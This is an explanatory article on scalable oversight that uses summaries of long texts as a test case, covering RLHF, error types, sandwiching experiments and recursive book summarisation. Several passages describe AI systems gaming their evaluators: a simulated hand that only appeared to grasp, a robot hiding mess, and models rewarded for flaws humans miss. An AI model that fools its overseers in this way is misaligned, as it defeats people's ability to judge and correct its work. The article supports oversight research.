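# Summarisation as a test of scalable oversight, and why errors in summaries of long texts are hard to find

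## Scalable oversight, summaries and the kinds of error they contain

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving AI systems reliable feedback on tasks that people find hard to evaluate directly. Developers train models on this feedback, so if the people judging a model's work cannot tell good work from bad, training pushes the model towards work that looks good to them. Much of the research on this problem uses summaries of long texts. A summary takes minutes to read but far longer to check against the text.

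*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of five research problems about accidents in machine learning, first stated the problem. It describes a designer who knows the right objective, or at least has some way of evaluating it, but can't practically do so often. In the paper's example, the designer of an office-cleaning robot wants to maximise how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training attempt, so the robot learns from signals that are easier to check, such as whether the user seems happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. These usually agree with the real objective, but not when the robot hides a mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues hoped that a few detailed inspections, combined with many easier checks, could teach the robot which of the easier signals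 to trust.

The constraint in that version is time, so *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) restates the problem as training an agent with sparse human feedback. Later definitions emphasise difficulty. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) asks how to give feedback on tasks that are difficult for humans to evaluate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes another definition from 2022, which concerns systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Lack of time and difficulty are not quite the same problem, since a few spare hours are enough to inspect an office but may not help someone who cannot follow a proof. Overseeing summaries is closer to the 2016 version, because all the evidence is in the text and a patient reader can usually understand it. Success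 at it is therefore weaker evidence about tasks the judge cannot understand.

### How judgements become training

The standard way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts in three steps. First, human raters read a post with two summaries and chose the better one. Next, a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices from about 65,000 of these comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the summarising model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. A penalty kept the summariser from moving too far from its starting point and producing kinds of text that were absent from the reward model's training data.

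The reward model takes a post and a summary and returns a single number, $r$. For summaries A and B of the same post, it predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the summary the rater chose.

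The rater's choice is the only information about quality in this procedure. If summary A contains a wrong date, and a rater misses it and prefers A for its smoother prose, the comparison still counts in A's favour. Saunders and colleagues describe the resulting incentive as one to produce outputs in which humans don't find flaws, which is a weaker demand than producing flawless outputs.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports an early case in which a simulated robot hand trained to grasp objects learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth, and left the learning method unchanged. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves that if evaluators see only part of what happened and standard RLHF settles on behaviour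 that is not truly optimal, the agent must exaggerate its results more, or spend more effort justifying its behaviour, than an optimal agent would.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers RLHF and several related methods in the same chapter. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the raters' comparisons without a separate reward model, so it depends on the raters as RLHF does. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI system supplies the judgements, so the method depends on what that system can detect.

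### One passage and three errors

A summary's source is the text it summarises. A summary, or a single claim in it, is faithful if the source supports it. Coverage is how much of the source's important content the summary includes, and an omission is important content that it leaves out. Stiennon and colleagues had raters score faithfulness, which they called accuracy, and coverage separately from 1 to 7. A summary containing any statement absent from the source post, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy. A summary missing one piece of information needed to understand the situation scored 4 for coverage.

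An invented news item can serve as a source:

> The Harrow Lane footbridge closed on 3 March after an inspector found rust in two of its eight support cables. Denby & Sons replaced both cables for the council, at a cost of £140,000. The first delivery of new cable failed a strength test, which added three weeks to the work. The bridge reopened on 19 May, and walkers and cyclists returned the same day. The council's engineer has barred maintenance vehicles from the bridge until her team tests the other six cables in the autumn.

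And here is a summary of it:

> The Harrow Lane footbridge closed on 3 March after an inspector found rust in two support cables. Denby & Sons, a local firm, replaced both for £140,000. The bridge reopened on 19 April, and walkers and cyclists are using it again.

The reopening date in the summary, 19 April, contradicts the news item, which gives 19 May. A reader can find the error by looking up that one date in the news item, and in a longer text a keyword search would probably be enough to find it.

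The words "a local firm" are unsupported, but nothing in the news item contradicts them, so the reader cannot find a sentence that shows the error. A search for "Denby" turns up one mention, which does not include the firm's location. In a longer article, that search might miss a later reference such as "the contractor, whose yard is behind the station". To be sure the words are unsupported, the reader has to check the whole source.

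The summary also omits the six untested cables and the ban on vehicles. The reader has no suspicious phrase to start from, because the summary could omit these facts even if every word in it were correct. To find the omissions, the reader has to know the whole source and judge what matters in it. Saunders and colleagues' instructions for collecting supporting quotations reflect this difference. Raters had to highlight words in the summary when reporting an inaccuracy, but words in the passage when reporting a coverage flaw.

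All of this takes under a minute when the source is five sentences long. The science-fiction stories in SQuALITY, a collection used in research on long summaries, average 5,194 words, and their summaries average 227. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, found that locating the relevant evidence was the slowest part of checking a sentence, even with shorter documents. They built a tool that highlighted likely passages for their two annotators.

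Omission also depends on a judgement of importance. The summary leaves out the three-week delay as well, and a taxpayer might count that as a flaw where a cyclist would not. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by extracting factual entities from the source, from a reference summary and from the model's summary. It then defines two sets:

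$$E^{\text{hall}} = E^{\text{gen}} \setminus (E^{\text{src}} \cup E^{\text{ref}}), \qquad E^{\text{omit}} = E^{\text{ref}} \setminus E^{\text{gen}}.$$

Hallucinated entities appear in the model's summary but in neither the source nor the reference. Omitted entities are those in the reference that the model left out. Omissions can't be defined from the source alone, because a summary leaves out most of its source on purpose, so someone first has to decide what the summary should include.

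A summary can have poor coverage even if every statement in it is faithful. *LOOMSUM* (2026), a study of summarising long documents that mix text and tables, calls this grounded omission. It also describes an error that falls between the ones above, in which the summary connects correct facts wrongly. An example would be "The bridge closed because new cable failed a strength test" when the bridge had closed before the test. The source would support each half of the sentence, so a reader would have to compare two parts of the source to find the error.

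### True, but not in the source

Suppose Denby & Sons really has its yard two streets from the bridge. "A local firm" is then true, but the source still doesn't support it. Ding and colleagues put such statements in a separate category. In their definitions, $D$ is the source, $E$ is outside knowledge of the world, $s$ is a sentence of the summary, and $\vDash$ means "logically implies".

| Label | Condition | In the footbridge example |
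|---|---|---|
| Supported | $D \vDash s$ | The bridge closed on 3 March |
| Contradicting | $D \vDash \neg s$ | The bridge reopened on 19 April |
| Out-Dependent | $D \nvDash s$, but $E \cup D \vDash s$ | Denby & Sons is a local firm, if outside evidence confirms it |
| Fabricated | $D \nvDash s$, $D \nvDash \neg s$ and $E \cup D \nvDash s$ | Denby & Sons is a local firm, if no outside evidence does |

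In their example, an article mentioned that Jack Nicklaus had collected six green jackets, and a summary credited him with winning the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would say the article plainly supports this, but anyone else would need to look up what the jacket means.

An older classification, in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), divides errors into intrinsic ones, which misuse material from the source, and extrinsic ones, which bring in material from elsewhere. An intrinsic error need not contradict the source. For example, *InFi-Check* (2026) lists as intrinsic a change from a forecast that cinema takings "should still reach" $9 billion to a statement that they reached it. The forecast is compatible with that statement but does not establish it.

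Researchers disagree about whether true additions are errors. One of the systems in the 2020 study summarised an article about the London mayoral election and correctly added the year, 2016, which the article did not mention. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions if they were factual and improved the summary, though over 90% of the extrinsic errors they found were false. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, object to checking against the source alone because human writers more often add outside facts deliberately, as context, while models more often make them up. On one of their five datasets, where the task invited explanations of technical terms, human summaries scored below the average of five recent models when checked only against the source. Their scores recovered when outside knowledge counted as evidence.

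That objection is fair if the aim is to rank writers. The strict rule has a practical advantage for testing oversight, though, because it limits the evidence to one document that both the rater and the experimenter have. Under that rule, "a local firm" is unfaithful regardless of where the yard is.

Unsupported statements also seem to be much more common than contradictions. Of the 2,044 summary sentences that Ding and colleagues labelled, about 74% were faithful and 9% depended on outside knowledge. About 15% were fabrications or contradictions, and fabrications made up 12%, which leaves roughly 3% for contradictions. For GPT-5, a leading model at the time, about 6% of sentences were fabrications or contradictions. *Faithful by Design* (2026) likewise found unsupported claims to be the worst of six kinds of fault in model-written summaries of clinical trials, with a mean score of 1.55 on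 a scale from 1 to 3. That figure is rough, because a single annotator scored only 51 outputs. Still, both results suggest that contradictions, which a reader can settle with one lookup, are less common than unsupported statements.

### Copied words, whole summaries and single claims

An extractive summary copies sentences or phrases from its source, and an abstractive summary puts the content into new words. The difference is a matter of degree. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) measured how extractive summaries are by the share of their two-word sequences that also occur in the source. The share was 54% for the abstracts of biomedical papers and 16% for the SQuALITY story summaries. A rater can check a copied sentence by finding it in the source, although copying doesn't prevent omissions. With an abstractive summary, the rater has to decide whether two differently worded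 statements mean the same thing, and a keyword search may miss the relevant passage.

Raters can also judge a summary as a whole or claim by claim. In the comparisons used for RLHF, they judge whole summaries and make a single choice. Liu and colleagues had raters score separate qualities and found a trade-off that an overall preference would have hidden. Human summaries scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on coherence.

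Checking by claim means splitting the summary into small statements and comparing each with the source. The footbridge summary splits into about seven: the closing date, the rust, who replaced the cables, that the firm is local, the cost, the reopening date and the return of walkers and cyclists. Five are faithful. Krishna and colleagues average such judgements, which gives 5/7, or 0.71. Most benchmarks use a stricter convention, which Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) describe in *Averaging Bias* as the conjunctive rule: a summary is faithful only if every part of it is. The score is then the lowest individual judgement, here 0. The average also depends on how finely one splits the summary. If each of the three sentences is judged as a whole, only the first is free of error, so the average falls to 0.33, while the minimum stays at 0.

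Neither calculation accounts for the six untested cables, because no claim in the summary is about them. The summary's first sentence alone would score a perfect 1 by both methods, though it covers even less of the news item.

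## Why oversight is tested on summaries

Researchers test oversight on summaries partly because a summary takes much longer to check than to read, even though summaries are awkward to score and other tasks have clearer right answers. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarise whole novels. Raters took over 12 hours on average to read a novel, but the model's summaries were several hundred words long and could be read in a few minutes. The researchers estimated that the time it took to collect 100,000 training examples from parts of books would have been enough for at most 2,000 examples from whole books. Checking summaries of shorter texts is also slow. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) reports that specialists spent over 120 hours on 200 summaries,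 or about 36 minutes each, including the time to annotate concepts and give reasons for their scores.

An experimenter also has to find out whether the rater was right, which is easier when all the evidence is in one document. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) used health advice from the language model GPT-3 as its main example of a model that may know more than its supervisors. Checking health advice can take a specialist, a literature search or a trial that nobody has run, whereas an experimenter can check whether a summary names the right murderer by reading the novel.

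This works less well when the source is famous. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) point out in *QuALITY* that NarrativeQA, an older collection of questions about books and film scripts, mostly uses works widely discussed in the texts language models train on. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-3 could match or beat the best published results on those questions by most measures without seeing even a summary.

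Researchers can easily adjust how hard a summary is to check by changing the length of the source or the deadline, without changing what the rater has to judge. When Saunders and colleagues tested AI assistance, they used their longer passages, of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens (words or pieces of words), to see a larger effect. Raters also don't need rare expertise to check summaries of stories and news. Pang and colleagues recruited their readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Checking summaries of headache research does require such expertise.

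Long texts also divide into parts. A summary of chapter summaries is still a summary, so the same model and the same raters can work at every level. Wu and colleagues built their method on this, though they say that how many other tasks divide this well is an open question.

Finally, people want summaries. Cotra's essay argued that researchers should practise on useful tasks, guessing that if a task has no value or interest, training a model to do it well is probably too easy to teach them much. The essay lists summarisation among "fuzzy" tasks, for which no simple program can supply an adequate training signal, unlike Go, where the rules determine who has won.

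### Sandwiching

In 2021 no model outperformed people at most tasks, which made it hard to test methods for supervising one that did. Cotra proposed a method called sandwiching, which starts with choosing a task at which a model is better than one group of people (the novices) and worse than another (the experts). The novices then try to get work from the model that is as good as the experts could have got from it. In one of Cotra's examples, people who can't program supervise a model that writes code.

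*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a full experimental design. The experts stay out until the end, because people supervising a model that surpasses everyone would have no experts to ask. The novices have to decide for themselves when the model has become reliable, and the experts then assess the result. If it is poor, the researchers revise the method and start again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, with no expert to catch mistakes.

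Cotra thought that the Reddit experiments of Stiennon and colleagues fell short of a test of scalable oversight. Their model wrote better summaries than the people who wrote the posts, but raters could still evaluate those summaries because the posts were short enough to read in full, so any rater could know as much as anyone about what a post contained.

Programmers and translators need years of training, but reading a long story is enough to make someone more expert on it than an equally able person who hasn't read it. Bowman and colleagues used this difference in half of their experiment. Participants had five minutes per question to answer questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. They could consult a chat assistant that had the story in its input. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice dataset that is separate from the SQuALITY summaries.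 Pang and colleagues had already measured how well people did on QuALITY with no time limit, and the experiment used that result as the expert score. The other half of the experiment used MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, for which participants lacked knowledge rather than time.

| Correct answers | QuALITY, five minutes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 49% | 57% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 67% | 66% |
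| People with the model | 77% | 75% |
| People with the model, weighted majority vote | 86% | 78% |
| Experts | 94% (readers with no time limit) | 90% (an estimate) |

On both tasks, people working with the assistant did better than either the people or the assistant did alone. With the stories, participants could check the assistant's answers by asking it for a quotation and looking for that in the text, or by searching the text for an unusual term from the answer, such as "radium gun". The assistant was less useful on questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, where it tended to invent things. Participants who knew little about a subject sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident.

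The experiment was small, with results from four participants per task. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they never had to judge for themselves whether their approach was working. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one person from each task for doing too well unaided. The person excluded from QuALITY got 89% right, apparently because they read unusually fast, and a fast enough reader doesn't count as a novice if novices lack only reading time.

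*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) takes up a broader criticism of QuALITY experiments from a 2024 paper by Kenton and colleagues. Future AI systems will probably exceed people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, whereas the judge in these experiments mainly lacks information, which someone can supply by quoting the right paragraph. The 2026 study therefore used a task outside its judges' expertise and several ways of making the debaters more capable than the judges.

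The criticism is weaker if the aim is to oversee summaries themselves, since people often ask for a summary because they haven't read the source.

### What an answer key gains and loses

A QuALITY question has one correct option out of four, so an experimenter can score a judgement immediately. Writers read each text and wrote ten questions about it. For each question, five people tried to answer with only 45 seconds, and three to five others answered after reading the whole text without a time limit. The answer key is the majority answer among the untimed readers and the writer. Of the 6,737 questions, 3,360 count as hard because most of the 45-second readers got them wrong. To check the key, Pang and colleagues had three new people answer a sample of 367 questions without a time limit, and their majority vote matched the key on 93.5% of them.

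Researchers can tell when an oversight method has failed if they have an answer key. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites two 2022 papers in which Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. If those people had been rating summaries with no known correct rating, a method that only made them more confident might have looked successful.

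But the answer key is so clean partly because Pang and colleagues discarded about 12% of the questions, where readers reached no majority answer or mostly found the question ambiguous or unanswerable. A rater can't discard the ambiguous sentences of a summary. A question also tells the reader what to look for. "When will the engineer test the other six cables?" would direct a reader to the omission in the footbridge summary, which a rater would have to notice unprompted. And most questions can be answered from a fairly small part of the text. Even for the hard questions, readers judged that a third of the text or more was needed in only 26% of their ratings.

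Code and mathematics problems can have answer keys that don't depend on readers agreeing. Saunders and colleagues ran part of their study on problems that a program can check. If a model says that 505,579 + 900,050 = 1,505,629, the program can find the wrong digit, so it can also tell a valid critique from an invalid one. For each such task, they generated 100,000 problems to start training, with no human labels. The experimenter also doesn't have to hide anything from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses code and logic problems, the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer, so the debaters' advantage has to come from skill.

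These tasks don't involve disagreement about what makes a good answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of models trained on mathematics, acknowledges that results may differ on tasks with value judgements or ambiguous correctness, and that these tasks are the most relevant to scalable oversight. Judging how well a summary covers its source is a task of this kind.

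An answer key that only marks verdicts right or wrong also can't show whether a judge found the actual error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) observe in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight experiments test whether the judge reaches the correct verdict, and far fewer test whether the judge found the error. A judge who rejects a flawed proof because of a harmless step is still marked correct, even though the same approach may fail on harder problems. Knowing where the errors are also helps researchers explain failures. If judges become less accurate as debates get harder, researchers can check whether the debaters were still pointing out real flaws or had started to persuade the judge with bad arguments.

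Recchia and colleagues therefore assembled five datasets of long worked solutions, in fields including medicine, mathematics, programming and the invented language Lojban. For most of the flawed solutions, the datasets include the error's location or a description of it, which makes it possible to check whether someone who calls a solution flawed has found the actual error. On the medical questions, the best model's verdicts earned an F1 score of 0.94, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, but the best rate for naming the right error was 80%. One clinician had an F1 score of 0.55 and named the right error 34% of the time. The hardest set contained arguments about computer code that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. The best model found the fault in 40% of these, and the human experts in 26%.

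Recchia and colleagues consider the summarisation task of Saunders and colleagues relatively simple compared with problems that take deep expertise to check. The comparison is fair, but expertise is expensive and experts still disagree, with agreement varying widely between Recchia and colleagues' datasets. They also warn that errors inserted on purpose may differ from those a deceptive model would make. Models already match or exceed their estimates of expert performance on most of the datasets, so tests that use these datasets will need models or people of lower ability as judges.

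### Doubts about the summarisation task

Saunders and colleagues had serious doubts about their own choice of task. They had no objective way to judge the quality of a summary or a critique of one. Raters with AI assistance reported more flaws, but some of the extra flaws were trivial. A misleading critique of a good summary could also look just like a good critique of a poor one. Raters comparing two summaries agreed about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and agreement was no better when they compared critiques.

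Planting flaws partly solves this problem. Saunders and colleagues had people write some summaries with a deliberate flaw and record it, so that each had at least one known error to look for. Those summaries may still have an unknown number of other flaws. The warning about artificial errors applies here too, since a person trying to mislead a reader may not make the mistakes that a model makes.

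Raters may also want different things from a summary, and then no summary will satisfy all of them. Saunders and colleagues suggest that critiques could still help, because each rater could use the ones they care about without having to find every flaw. Their task also set a topic for each summary, which left less room for disagreement. If the topic of the footbridge summary is "remaining restrictions on the bridge", for example, the ban on maintenance vehicles clearly belongs in it.

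The task was also too easy to show how much assistance could help. Even the longest passages had fewer than 4,096 tokens, and evaluating a summary took about ten minutes at most, so assistance could save little time. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a blog post about the study, adds that the models weren't more capable than humans. The experiment therefore lacked a model that knows more than its supervisors, which sandwiching requires. Saunders and colleagues found it encouraging that assistance helped even on an easy task, but accept that the result might not hold for harder ones.

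Longer sources are the obvious remedy, but they make the reference judgement more expensive. Wu and colleagues had already shown that raters could work with book summaries, but someone has to spend 12 hours becoming the expert on a single novel, and an answer key like QuALITY's would need several such readers per book. QuALITY keeps its costs down to $9.10 per question by limiting texts to 6,000 words and asking up to 20 questions about each.

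Planting flaws also helps with this problem, because an experimenter who changes one fact in a faithful summary knows what the error is, however long the book. Someone still has to check that the original summary was faithful and that nothing in the book supports the altered claim, but that is a narrower task than finding every flaw in a new summary.

### Research since 2025

Saunders and colleagues suggested that future work use harder tasks with more objective answers, such as code, mathematics, riddles and questions about whole books. Much of the recent research on oversight has moved in that direction, including the debate studies on mathematics, code and logic. Summaries are still used, but often as a secondary task. *Critique-RL* (2025), which trains models to write critiques, reports its experiment on news summaries in an appendix. A reward model scores those summaries, so the experiment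 can't show whether a human reader would have noticed the flaws.

Studies of critiques and of human raters have also moved to material other than summaries. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), paid raters checked factual claims for which no single source contains all the evidence. They did so while seeing different parts of an AI system's output, some of which included quotations from websites. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) is closer to summarisation, since a caption condenses a video much as a summary condenses a text. The researchers planted errors in the critiques instead of the captions to measure separately how much it matters that a critique is accurate, complete and constructive.

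This shift doesn't mean that models have mastered summarisation. Liu and colleagues compared human and model summaries. Before releasing their paper, they also gave it to five recent models, asked each for an abstract, and catalogued the errors. Few people know a text better than its authors, so a sandwiching experiment could use them as experts without paying anyone to read the source.

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, raise a similar problem because they can leave a record too long for the user to read closely. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people missed small but important errors when they reviewed a list of an agent's steps with summaries in between. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more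 confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests how well eight models, acting as reviewers, identify the consequential decisions in an agent's work. The source is the agent's record, which is less convenient than a story because it may not show everything the agent's actions changed, and a reviewer may need to understand code to follow it.

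## Judging a book summary without reading the book

Reading a novel takes a rater about 12 hours, so Wu and colleagues trained their model by splitting the work into small summarising tasks that a person could do or judge in minutes without reading the whole book. The model wrote believable summaries of novels, and a few were about as good as a person's. But raters would miss some of its errors even if they judged every small task correctly.

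### From passages to a book

A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, at chapter breaks or blank lines where possible, and the model summarises each passage. The program then joins the summaries in order, 10 to 13 at a time, and the model summarises each joined text. This repeats until a single summary remains. The tasks form a tree, usually with four levels, and only the lowest level contains the author's own words.

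| Level | What the model reads | Tasks per book | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 600 tokens of the book | About 200 | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | About 20 | 192 tokens |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from level 1 | About 3 (estimated from the other figures) | 384 tokens |
| 3 | The summaries from level 2 | 1 | 384 tokens |

For each task, the model also receives the immediately preceding summaries from the same level, as many as will fit. These provide some context from earlier in the story, but nothing from later in the book.

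Raters first wrote summaries for individual tasks, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Later the model wrote several summaries for a task, raters compared them in pairs, and the researchers used the comparisons for RLHF, much as Stiennon and colleagues had done. Above level 0, the input summaries came from the best model available at the time, because paying people to write them all would have cost too much. Each comparison affected only the task it was about, so if a poor summary of chapter 3 spoiled the summary of the whole book, the chapter 3 task received no penalty.

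At level 0, reading a passage took about two and a half minutes, writing a summary took four, and comparing two summaries took one and a half. Across all levels, writing a summary or making a set of three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes. Reading and summarising a whole book took over 13 hours, so Wu and colleagues estimate that each training example would cost over 50 times more without the decomposition.

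The saving depends on having raters judge a summary only against its direct input. At the top of the tree, that input is about three summaries, totalling at most about 1,150 tokens, which together cover a book of perhaps 100,000 words. If one of those summaries contains a false statement, the rater has to treat that statement as true.

Wu and colleagues considered a less strict version, in which the rater at each level would judge the summary as an account of that whole stretch of the book. The rater would use the lower-level summaries as a guide and could open the book whenever those summaries were confusing or contradictory. The researchers liked this idea and thought it might reduce the build-up of errors. They didn't try it because their models could process only 2,048 tokens at once and because it would have complicated their software and made the raters' work harder.

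### The verdict of people who had read the books

Someone did have to read the books to judge the final summaries. The researchers chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two raters read each book, wrote a summary, and then scored the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. In Cotra's sandwiching proposal, these readers correspond to the experts, and the raters who worked inside the tree correspond to the novices.

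The two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model-written summaries were better, slightly more than the 75% Saunders and colleagues found with short passages. The studies differ too much for a close comparison, but a book's length doesn't seem to stop people from agreeing about its summary once they have read the book.

Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got the same scores, but their average was much higher. The model's whole-book summaries also scored clearly lower than its summaries on any of the smaller tasks, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating on the way up the tree. This gap is the best evidence in the study that good ratings inside the tree don't guarantee a good summary of the book.

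One of the books was *In an Instant*, a novel about a girl called Finn who dies in a crash and watches over her family and her best friend, Mo. In a model's summary, Mo dies in the crash, and two paragraphs later Mo is watching her mother at a wedding. The summary's average accuracy score was 1.5. Confusion between characters was the problem raters reported most often. Pronouns and long dialogues made it worse, and the researchers suspect that joining summaries together did too.

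Omissions were also common. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency, an omission almost anyone would notice without opening the book. Raters found that summaries of new fantasy novels often left out how the imaginary world worked, which only someone who had read the novel would notice.

### How each step can look right

In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The request is for a dance, but this is clear only from the rest of the chapter, and the model summarised it as a request for "her hand in marriage". A rater who had only that passage could reasonably accept the summary.

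At the next level the error is even harder to catch, because the marriage proposal is now part of the input. A summary that repeats it is faithful to everything the rater can see, and one that leaves it out might lose marks for coverage, since a proposal is a major event. Wu and colleagues list as an advantage of the tree that a person can trace a statement in the final summary back to the original text, but here that would lead to a passage that seems to support the mistake.

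The model also added facts from its earlier training. Its summary of *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy, mentioned characters from the trilogy who are not in the prequel. A careful rater could catch this at the level where the names first appear, because they are not in the input. If that rater misses them, every rater at a higher level will find the names in their own input and have no reason to object.

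Other failures are omissions rather than false statements. Suppose that in chapter 2 of a detective novel a maid complains that the hall clock runs slow, and in chapter 30 the slow clock disproves the murderer's alibi. A good summary of chapter 2 leaves out the clock. Raters were instructed to penalise needless small details, so a rater who preferred a summary without the clock would be following the instructions. When the model reaches chapter 30, it has only summaries of the earlier chapters, and none of them includes the clock. The final summary may name the murderer correctly without explaining how the detective knew.

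A theme can disappear in the same way. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds up through many small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. The theme may be central to the book but absent from everything the top-level rater reads. Wu and colleagues think a model that learned how to divide each book might avoid some problems of a fixed division, but perhaps not this one.

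Ordinary losses add up as well. As an illustration, with an invented figure, suppose that every summary keeps 90% of the important points in its input. After $k$ levels the share of the book's important points that remains is

$$0.9^k, \qquad 0.9^3 \approx 0.73, \qquad 0.9^4 \approx 0.66.$$

If each summary covers 90% of its input, three levels of summarising leave 73% of the book, and the four levels of a typical tree of summaries leave 66%. A rater at any level would see 90% coverage and could fairly give a high score, but no rater would see that the final summary covers only 66% of the book. Real losses are less even, because a murder that comes up in every chapter will probably reach the final summary, while a detail mentioned once, such as a slow clock, is lost at the first step.

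To roughly gauge how much information is lost, the researchers ran a small test of whether summaries at the top of the tree could answer 100 questions from NarrativeQA. They judged that 10 could be answered correctly and another 12 in part or by inference. When they gave the model the question at every step, so that it could keep the relevant details, the number answered correctly rose to 29, with another 8 in part or by inference. Many questions were paired with the wrong book, so neither result could have come close to 100. The improvement still suggests that many of the answers were in the text, and that the model had dropped them while summarising because nothing marked them as important.

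### Training on the upper levels

Feedback on the upper levels did not noticeably improve summaries of full books, although those tasks are the most like summarising a book and might have taught the model to correct for some of this. The researchers first trained only on the first part of each tree, meaning the first 10 to 13 passages and the summary that combines them, and later on tasks from the whole tree. The models from both stages did about equally well on full books, though the last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

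Wu and colleagues offer several possible reasons. They had done little tuning of their largest models because of the cost. The input summaries got worse higher up the tree, and raters agreed less when the input was less coherent, so their comparisons there were a noisier signal. Each round of training also changed the model's summaries lower down, which made its input higher up unfamiliar.

They also suspected the mix of tasks. Only about a third of the reinforcement learning tasks came from level 0, although most of the tasks in a real book are at that level. The best model trained on the whole tree had lost some quality at the lower levels in exchange for gains at the higher ones. But the last model was worse at every level, which counts against this explanation, and the researchers could not rule out a bug or bad luck.

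The finding about rater agreement matters most for oversight. Raters' judgements of the upper-level summaries come closest to judging the whole book, but they were less reliable whenever the model had summarised the lower levels poorly.

### What longer context windows change

Wu's team needed the tree partly because GPT-3 could read so little text at once, and that limit has largely gone. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at one time. OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, about 500 times the size of GPT-3's. Anthropic lists one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and several of its other models. The books in Wu's study averaged roughly 120,000 tokens, so most novels now fit whole. Anthropic's product announcement *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* states that the "lossy summarization"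 that work with long texts used to require is no longer needed.

In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models questions about full-length novels. The English novels averaged over 250,000 tokens. Giving a model the whole text could work much better than having it search for relevant passages, but most of the models still struggled with texts that long. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. *LongNovel* (2026), a collection of novel summaries for testing error detection, notes that larger context windows have not stopped models from inventing things in summaries of long texts. For the Chinese novels in *LongNovel*, human annotators summarised sections of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, and their joined summaries served as the standard for the longer ones.

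A model given the whole book may also rely on memory. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that two models wrote from the full text of 25 well-known books with summaries they wrote from memory alone. The full-text summaries were better overall, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others, the summaries from memory were often better. So a good summary of a famous book is weak evidence that the model has read the text carefully.

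Recursive summarising is still used when a text is too long for the model's context window. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) uses it for such books, alongside a method that updates one running summary as the model reads. The agents in *MEMENTO* (2026) have windows of only 16,000 to 20,000 tokens but answer questions about books of up to 2.5 million tokens. They write notes for themselves each time the window fills up, and lose anything they fail to note unless they search for it again.

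Bringing the original text back in at each step can reduce some of the errors. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) tested this on court documents and novels of over 100,000 tokens, using Llama 3.1 models. When the model merged summaries, it received passages from the source either alongside the summaries or in place of them. Versions of this method beat plain merging on nearly every measure. The most consistent version kept the summaries and added important sentences from the source as evidence. It resembles the less strict rule that Wu's team had considered for raters, except that here the model has access to the book. All the measures were automatic, and some of them compare a summary with the source, which favours summaries built from source passages. The results therefore don't show how many errors a human reader would have found.

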